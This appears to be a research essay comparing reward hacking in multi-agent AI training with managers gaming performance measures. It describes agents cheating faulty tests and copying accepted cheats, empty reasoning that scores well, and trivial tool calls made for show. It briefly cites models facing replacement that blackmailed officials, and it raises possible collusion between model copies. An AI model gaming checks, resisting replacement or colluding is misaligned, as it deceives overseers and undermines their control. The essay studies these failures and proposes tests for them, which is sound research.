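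Even with the count fixed, the reward still didn't depend on the answer. Dariani and colleagues also applied the corrected reward to models that had already learned from worked examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tool score rose from 94.8 to 95.9 while the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. With two other models, correct answers rose by 3.0 and 2.5 points. The test had only 200 questions, so the fall amounts to 11 answers and may be due to chance. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers published both the local score and the overall result, before and after adding a local reward.

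A badly chosen penalty has the opposite effect. *S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model to reason about scientific images, first used a tool score that was perfect when the model made no calls, and the model stopped using tools. The score was then changed so that no calls scored zero, one call scored full marks and further calls scored less, and a bonus was added for using a tool at all. The model went back to using tools. But one pointless call would also get full marks, so the fix works only if the reward for the answer leads the model to choose a useful call.

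Zhang describes tying the tool reward to success on the whole task as a way to prevent needless calls, but this only partly works. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) compares models trained to zoom in on parts of an image. One version earned reward only for correct answers, while another earned an extra 0.1 when it used the tool and answered correctly. The bonus led to more calls that corrected a wrong answer, but also to more calls that spoiled an answer the model would have got right without the tool.

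If the model would be right 95% of the time without zooming, its expected reward is 0.95. If zooming lowers its accuracy to 87%, its expected reward is 0.87 × 1.1 = 0.957, so it should still zoom to maximize its reward.

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't prevent waste either. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that an unnecessary tool call doesn't lower the model's reward as long as the answer is still right. Its method uses a second model to judge whether each call was necessary and subtracts a penalty if it wasn't. That brings back a local measure, and the judge can be wrong.

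### Calls that succeed but don't matter

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes well-formed tool calls, such as searches, and gets the answer right, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the calls returned. The agent might already know the answer and search only for show. This is harder to detect than a wrong calculation, because a search result affects the answer only through the agent's reasoning.

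Ma and colleagues' main evidence is that a research agent rewarded for correct format and correct answers relied on fewer and fewer of its tools during training. An agent that had found the best tool would also use it more, so this doesn't prove gaming. Other results suggest that the agent chose its tools poorly. When they added an irrelevant tool, its score on a set of biomedical questions fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The score of an agent trained with their own method fell only from 45.6 to 43.9.

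Their method requires the agent to say whether its last search was helpful and to cite the passages it used. During training, they sometimes replace a cited passage with unrelated text. If the agent is just as confident that the search was helpful, it evidently wasn't relying on the passage, and it loses reward. This resembles checking whether anyone uses the accounts a branch has opened, and it is much harder to satisfy than a count of calls. However, it tests only what the agent says about the search, not whether replacing the passage would have changed the final answer.

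### One trivial call in SHARP

SHARP, which credits each worker by masking its reply, also rewards each agent for the average validity of its tool calls. *Who Deserves the Reward?* sets this term to 0 for an agent that makes no calls, so an agent can raise its score from 0 to the maximum of 1 by making one trivial call that runs without an error. An agent that makes two calls and gets an error on one scores 0.5, even if the other call found the answer.

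The term has a weight of only 0.1, against 0.9 for a correct answer, but SHARP, like GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small difference can count as much as a large one. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard question fail, whether or not the worker is masked. In four of them, the worker makes one trivial call and earns 0.1. In the other four, it tries two calls, one of which fails, and earns 0.05. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the attempts with one trivial call get an advantage of +1 and the more ambitious attempts get −1. Those are the same advantages that right and wrong answers would get if half the attempts had succeeded and nothing else differed.

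The tool term alone can therefore determine what the worker learns on questions that the team always gets wrong or always gets right. It is unknown whether SHARP's agents learned to make trivial calls, because the published comparisons remove the credit terms and keep the tool term.

The paper is also inconsistent, because the formula in the main text takes an average while the algorithm in the appendix takes a sum. With a sum, ten valid calls would earn 1.0, more than the 0.9 for a correct answer, and the danger would be that the agent makes too many calls instead of too few.

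### Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

The other well-studied local reward is for single steps of reasoning. As in the finer method that Shao and colleagues tried, a separate model (a process reward model) scores each step, and a step's credit is usually its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that using this sum quickly ruined training, and replaced it with a rule based on the lowest score. The table applies both rules to an invented solution.

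| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Plans | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Plans further | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Calculates wrongly | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, the model gets positive credit for starting to plan and negative credit for trying to calculate. It would earn 2.4 by stopping after the third step, compared with 1.5 for the full attempt. In the experiments, models learned to plan without solving anything. Under the lowest-score rule, every step up to the worst one shares the blame, and a solution can't earn extra reward just by having more steps.

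Training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. With the lowest-score rule, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the model did about as well as one trained only on whether its final answers were correct.

But at about training step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right and couldn't account for the missing solution. The lowest-score rule doesn't prevent this, since a reply that never attempts a calculation contains no bad step. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. Their published test scores come from the best version saved during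 training, so they don't reflect the drop in correct answers.

In another case, the comparison between attempts penalized replies with more steps, so the model put its whole solution into one enormous step. Toshiba's managers had exploited a boundary between companies, whereas the model could choose where to put the boundaries between its steps.

The most useful fix was to check some final answers. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems and used step scores on every problem. Training was then stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model trained on final answers alone. However, nine tenths of that difference comes from a single test of 40 problems, so the gain in stability is better established than the gain in accuracy.

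Checking answers doesn't fully protect against gaming either. In a run that gave the step scores double weight, the answer checker accepted some long, repetitive replies. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such reply.

### Cheating that spreads between agents at work

All of these models learned to game a reward during training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) instead studied agents based on six finished commercial models, which were not trained on anything the agents did. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

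When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" went on to cheat 94% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because agents were more likely to see a cheat on problems where cheating was easy. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what was in the record. When the record showed one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%, and GPT-5.6 Luna 96% instead of 44%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

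The label mattered a great deal. Telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating to 30 out of 68, compared with 4 out of 68 among agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 out of 172 cheats, but the rejected work still showed other agents a way to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 who saw it cheated.

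Warnings from honest teammates worked best when they came early. In teams with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

These experiments show that a faulty check on one agent's work can mislead the rest of the team, even if nobody uses the check for training. They don't show that dividing a reward causes cheating, because no agent earned a reward. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work.

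In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding models until some learned to exploit their reward, then had them work with other agents. The exploit spread through shared code, shared memory and written plans, and small models passed it on to stronger ones. It also biased task assignment towards the agents that cheated. A head office has the same problem if it sends money to the division with the best score and that division has inflated its score.

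Vaid notes that in this study Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A ranking of models from one experiment may therefore not hold in another.

### What researchers have measured

Zhang's survey lists five ways teams of agents may exploit their rewards, with stronger evidence for some than for others. The table adds two failures from the experiments above.

| Failure | Evidence |
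|---|---|
| Redundant tool calls | Measured by Dariani and colleagues |
| Empty or one-step reasoning | Measured by Cheng and colleagues |
| Agents that stop contributing | Measured in the ReMA experiments |
| Avoiding tools altogether | Reported by the developers of *S1-VL* |
| Useless subagents | Named by Moonshot, without figures |
| Longer messages to please a judge | Listed by Zhang, without figures |
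| An agent and its AI judge drifting together | Listed by Zhang, without figures |

Most of the measured cases involve a single model whose reward covers several parts of its own work. The cases where agents stop contributing do involve several agents, but those agents shared one reward. So there is good evidence that models exploit local rewards, but very little on what happens when each agent in a team has its own.

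### Training with and without each local reward

To test whether AI agents game local rewards, researchers could train the same team on the same task with and without each reward, then score the finished work by a measure not used in training. For a team that writes research reports, one version would earn only a shared reward for the report. Others would also earn a reward for creating subagents, for valid tool calls, or for good reasoning steps. Experts who don't know which version wrote which report would then grade them all.

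Suppose the reward for valid calls raises the share of valid calls from 80% to 99%. If the experts' average grade rises from 60 to 70, the reward was worth adding, even if some of the calls are useless. If the grade stays at 60, the agents have learned to satisfy the measure without improving the report. Examining a sample of calls would show whether the agents made trivial calls or avoided errors that hadn't mattered. To test Kimi's method, researchers would need to compare one version that keeps the extra weights throughout training, one that reduces them to zero, and one that never has them. They could then remove subagents one at a time to see how many were useless.

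The grader used in training needs the same scrutiny. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to answer medical and science questions. During training, an AI model graded each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of reference graders scored the same answers but had no influence on training. When the training grader was a weak model that agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger grader, with 92% agreement, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If researchers compared teams only by the score used in training, they would mistake this gap for improvement.

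## Does evidence about managers apply to trained AI systems?

A sceptic can accept what happened at ADM and Wells Fargo and still deny that it has much to do with AI agents. ADM's executives had bonuses and reputations to protect, and Wells Fargo's staff feared losing their jobs. Managers also keep secrets from head office, and may have moved on before the consequences arrive. A subagent has no career to protect, may run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the orchestrator, and may work for only ten minutes. The designer can freeze it, read its log, or run the task again without it. If managers game their measures because of private interests and secrets, then a century of accounting evidence about them won't help anyone train a model.

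The sceptic is right about most of these differences, and some of them make the designer's job easier. But a score can push a unit in the wrong direction even if the unit has no interests of its own, and a little mathematics shows why.

### A manager and a training step

In 2002 the economist George Baker described distorted measures with a simple model, following work by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie in 1994. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) derives the model's main results. In the model, a manager splits effort among several tasks, and the list *a* records the effort on each. The list *f* records how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the company's value, and *g* records how much it adds to the manager's performance measure. Total value is *f*·*a* (the sum of the products of matching entries), and the measure is *g*·*a*. The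 manager's cost of effort is half the sum of the squared entries of *a*.

If the company pays *s* for each point of the measure, the manager's pay minus the cost of effort is highest when *a* = *sg*. The manager works on each task in proportion to its effect on the measure, and the company gets

$$f \cdot a = s\, f \cdot g = s\,|f|\,|g|\cos\theta$$

where |*f*| and |*g*| are the lengths of the two lists, drawn as arrows, and θ is the angle between them.

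Now replace the manager with a model. Let *f* and *g* stand for how fast value and reward rise as training increases each of the model's parameters. The direction that raises the reward fastest is *g*, so a small training step of size η changes the parameters by η*g*. Value then changes by about

$$f \cdot (\eta g) = \eta\,|f|\,|g|\cos\theta$$

This is the same expression, with the step size in place of the bonus.

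Suppose a search agent can improve by finding relevant sources and by leaving out those the writing agent doesn't need. The two matter equally, so *f* = (1, 1). The table compares three measures. Its last column uses Budde's result that the best bonus achieves cos²θ of the net gain possible with a perfect measure.

| What the measure counts | *g* | Angle | Value added by a step of length 0.1 | Share of the manager's possible net gain |
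|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills equally | (1, 1) | 0° | 0.14 | 100% |
| Relevant sources found | (1, 0) | 45° | 0.10 | 50% |
| All sources returned | (1, −0.5) | 72° | 0.04 | 10% |

Under the second measure, the agent never learns to select. Under the third, it gets worse at selecting, because leaving a source out lowers the count. Value still rises, but only because the agent's ability to find sources improves faster than its ability to select them declines. If *g* were (1, −2), every step would reduce value.

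A manager pursues the measure *g* because they are paid for it, but a model doesn't need a motive because the training algorithm adjusts it to increase *g*. The distortion therefore requires only a process that improves the measure, whether or not self-interest drives that process.

In training, GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model corresponds to the cost of effort. If we treat this penalty as λ/2 times the squared distance moved, which is reasonable for small changes, the best move is *g*/λ, so a weak penalty acts like a large bonus. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the penalty keeps the model where the reward is still accurate but also limits how much the model can learn.

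### Qualities that nobody scores

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI training more directly. They assume that an agent has a fixed budget of effort and that its behaviour partly follows the reward and partly follows the designer's real aims. Suppose the reward and the real aims influence the agent equally, and the reward covers only the first of two equally important qualities. The agent then behaves as if the qualities had weights of 1 and 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the first quality instead of 50%, and total value falls by about 5%. Wang and Huang assume only that the agent's behaviour fits this pattern, not that the agent calculates any of it.

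They also argue that a single score for the whole result can't solve the problem because one number controls only one direction of improvement, but in Baker's model one number is enough if *g* points the same way as *f*. A single grade for a research report works badly when the grader overlooks something important, and more grades would help only if they covered what the grader overlooked.

A measure is also hard to judge just from a list of what it counts. In an example of Budde's, only one of two tasks is valuable but the measure counts both equally, so the angle is 45° and we would expect the measure to achieve half of the possible gain. But if work on either task makes the other easier, the best plan includes some of each, and the measure achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

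A model's skills overlap in a similar way because they share parameters. Suppose the search agent is rewarded only for finding sources, and its improvement at finding them adds 1 unit of value. The total gain is 1.5 units if the training also improves its selection of sources by half as much, but only 0.5 if it worsens selection by that amount. A designer has to test which happens.

### Large steps, untried tricks and noise

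The formula for a training step holds only for small steps, because *f* and *g* change as the model changes. Suppose the search agent earns reward for every source it returns. At first it gets better at finding relevant sources. Once it finds them all, it can raise the count only by padding.

| Stage | Finding | Selecting | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds every relevant source | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
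| Pads as much as it can | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The measure rises throughout, while value rises and then falls back to zero. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a learner has to cross. They trained learners on rewards that differed from the true one by various angles and gradually increased how hard each learner optimized. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Their explanation, the same as in the table, is that a learner that reaches the limit of one kind of improvement has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Because they drew the rewards at random, the 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in language models.

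In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe such a turn in a small language model. They trained it on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. The training reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the problems and to zero after two.

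Deng and colleagues also compared the main direction of parameter movement by step 20 with that by step 80. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a run without reward hacking, where 1 means the same direction, and roughly 0.2 lower in the run with hacking, with some layers below 0.1. When they restricted the movement to a few directions learned from clean examples, the true reward was still 0.529 after two passes. This is a preliminary study of one small model, but it suggests that designers can limit the damage without first repairing the reward.

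Another difference is that a manager can plan a trick in advance, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model has tried. If a model would try a certain trick once in a million attempts and training consists of 200,000 attempts, there is only about an 18% chance that the trick ever occurs. But language models can also reason about how someone will check their work, so they may try some tricks early, as a few of Vaid's lone agents did without any training on the task.

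Noise also makes each training step miss *g* by a random amount. More runs reduce these errors but don't change the angle between *g* and *f*, so if the reward is distorted, the model follows the distortion more reliably.

### Organizations that learn the wrong lesson

Even people who want only what is best for their organization can give credit to the wrong actions. The clearest demonstration is the simulation by Denrell and colleagues, which leaves incentives out. An organization searches among 1,024 positions, each a string of ten zeros and ones. In each period, it can change one digit or stay where it is, and only the string of ten ones earns a reward. After each move, it updates its estimate *Q* of how valuable the action *a* was in position *s*:

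$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma\, Q(s',a')]$$

Here *R* is any reward it has just received, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best next action, and α is the speed of learning, set at 0.2. The number γ controls how much credit an action gets for leading to a promising position. Denrell and colleagues took this rule directly from reinforcement learning, and its basic idea goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959.

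The simulation covered 1,000 organizations, each of which solved the problem 100 times from random starting points. By the end, organizations needed about 22 periods to solve it with γ at 0.9, compared with about 192 with γ at zero, where only the final action before the reward ever got credit.

Organizations that credited many earlier actions at once improved quickly at first, then stopped improving and were overtaken by those that credited one step at a time. An organization's first search took more than 1,000 periods on average, and most of its moves were aimless. If it credited the last 30 moves before the solution, it turned part of a random walk into a routine. GRPO carries a similar risk when it gives every token of a successful attempt the same credit.

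Denrell and colleagues also tested what happens when newcomers who know nothing replace some of the staff. The newcomers did the most damage when they replaced the people responsible for the last step before the solution, because a mistake there sent the organization back into unfamiliar territory. A designer who replaces the writing agent in a trained team could have the same problem, since the other agents have learned to supply what the old one needed. But the new agent usually isn't ignorant, and it may be better than the one it replaces.

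*Organizational Learning as Credit Assignment* (Fang, 2012) used both simulations and experiments with people. In Fang's model, an organization gradually learns to recognize the stepping stones to its goal and so needs fewer steps to reach it. Fang reports that the model accounts for known patterns in how fast organizations improve, how their learning rates differ, and how they adapt to new environments.

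These models apply an idea from AI to companies, so they aren't independent evidence that lessons from companies apply to AI. The simulations show how the learning rule behaves, whether or not real managers follow it. Denrell and colleagues also left out changing conditions, rivals and misleading early rewards. We therefore can't tell from their work how much of the misplaced credit in real companies comes from honest mistakes and how much from gaming.

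### Secrets that are expensive to read

Managers' private information is a main reason transfer prices and budgets go wrong. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that subagents have private information too. A subagent's context window holds documents and tool results that the orchestrator hasn't seen. Nobody can easily read the subagent's reasons from its weights, and the explanation it writes may not match how it reached its answer.

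Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology could let an orchestrator see everything. They reply that some of a model's computation may remain uninterpretable, and that reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. The second reply is more convincing. Suppose ten subagents each read 100,000 tokens and return a 1,000-token report. The orchestrator can read 10,000 tokens of reports or a million tokens of sources, and if it reads all the sources, it hardly needs the subagents. But a designer can choose 20 runs at random and read their complete logs, which is much more than a head office can learn about how a manager spent the week.

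Withholding information is an incentive problem only if the agent gains by it. Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which models facing replacement blackmailed officials or leaked information in simulated companies. These tests show that a model's goals can conflict with those of the people in charge, but not that subagents deceive an orchestrator to protect a score. Many of the silent agents in Jha and colleagues' number task had planned to share their numbers. There is good evidence that useful information gets lost between agents, but little evidence that they hide it to increase their share of a reward.

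An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would let a search agent discover that one of its earlier sources was wrong, in a task where reporting the mistake would lower the agent's score but improve the final report. They would train one version on its own score and another on the grade for the report, then compare how often each version reported the mistake. They could also offer a small reward for corrections to see whether an agent hid the mistake or forgot it, since an agent that forgot would probably still not report it.

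### Bargains, shares and reruns

The findings about bargaining mostly don't apply to trained agents, because the designer sets their rewards and today's agents rarely negotiate over them. Research on how division managers agree on transfer prices would become relevant if agents paid one another for work. The closest evidence so far comes from Chang and colleagues' small auctions, where bids could fall nearly to zero without competition. No one seems to have tested whether language-model agents would refuse a worthwhile investment, as the battery manager did, because a partner would take half the gain.

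Holmström's theorem doesn't restrict how a designer sets rewards in training, because those rewards don't have to add up to the team's total output. The banks' experience with cheap internal funding still applies to computing power, because the agents have to share a limited supply of it.

The designer's biggest advantage over a head office is that the designer can rerun a task with one agent's work removed or one message replaced, as SHARP and C3 do. Wang and Huang point out that when another model calculates the reward, the designer can also often compute how strongly the reward responds to each quality before training starts. In Baker's terms, the designer can learn *g*. But the designer also needs *f*, which depends on what people value, and Wang and Huang would still have to ask experts or users for it.

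### 195,000 attempts at one measure

Training probably puts far more pressure on a measure than managers do. A manager who reports every quarter produces 40 results in ten years. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, one pass through 24,379 problems, with eight attempts at each, produced about 195,000 results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to the combination of an imperfect measure and strong optimization.

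*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that the loss of true reward from training on an imperfect measure grows exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens. A standard formula shows why. If a model is fully optimized under a penalty of strength λ, a reward that overrates a bad answer by one point multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$. That factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, 7.4 when λ is 0.5, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

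Adding tools may make this worse because there is more to check. Wang and Huang count one quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that have to work together. If every pair matters, 4 tools create 10 qualities and 20 tools create 210. A designer who can make two checks per tool covers 80% of the qualities in the smaller system and 19% in the larger one. Wang and Huang predict that a model with more tools will do worse on the qualities nobody checks, but they haven't tested this. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to make its own work harder to assess.

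On the other hand, a designer can stop training an AI system early, while a company can't stop its managers from learning how their bonus scheme works. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training that provably avoids the fall in true reward.

All this evidence is about training, so it doesn't establish that models exploit a given measure more than people would. To compare them, researchers could pay freelancers for every source they collected on a topic and train a model with the same reward. Experts would grade the collections at several points as the counts rose. If training leads to more exploitation than ordinary incentives do, the model's grades should fall further behind its counts than the freelancers' grades fall behind theirs.

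### Copies of one model

Agents with the same weights can still have conflicting interests. The four agents in Jha and colleagues' number task were copies of one model, but they often failed to share their numbers when each was rewarded only for its own answer. Shared weights didn't help because training credited each copy's messages only with that copy's own reward.

Copies could also cooperate to keep prices too low. Suppose two writing agents bid for sources worth 100 to either of them. Without the sources, they would have to write a report from memory, worth 40. If they compete, the price rises to 100 and neither makes a profit. If both bid 45, the search agent still has a reason to look for sources, and the writing agents share a profit of 55. But a designer who relied on the price would conclude that searching added only 5 to the result, when it added 60.

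Human bidders usually have to communicate and trust each other to collude, but two copies of a model might arrive at the same low bid without exchanging a message, because they reason alike. For divided rewards, this is speculation. The copies in Chang and colleagues' experiments competed well enough for the group to learn, but they were simple bidding programs. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread between language-model agents that could see one another's work, but they were imitating each other, not agreeing to share a gain.

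Researchers could test for collusion by training pairs of language-model agents to bid for work of known value, with each agent rewarded only for its own profit. Some pairs would be copies of one model, and others would be models from different companies. Half the pairs of each kind would be allowed to exchange messages. If copies settle on lower bids than unrelated models even when they can't communicate, a designer shouldn't rely on bidding between copies to keep prices close to the work's value.
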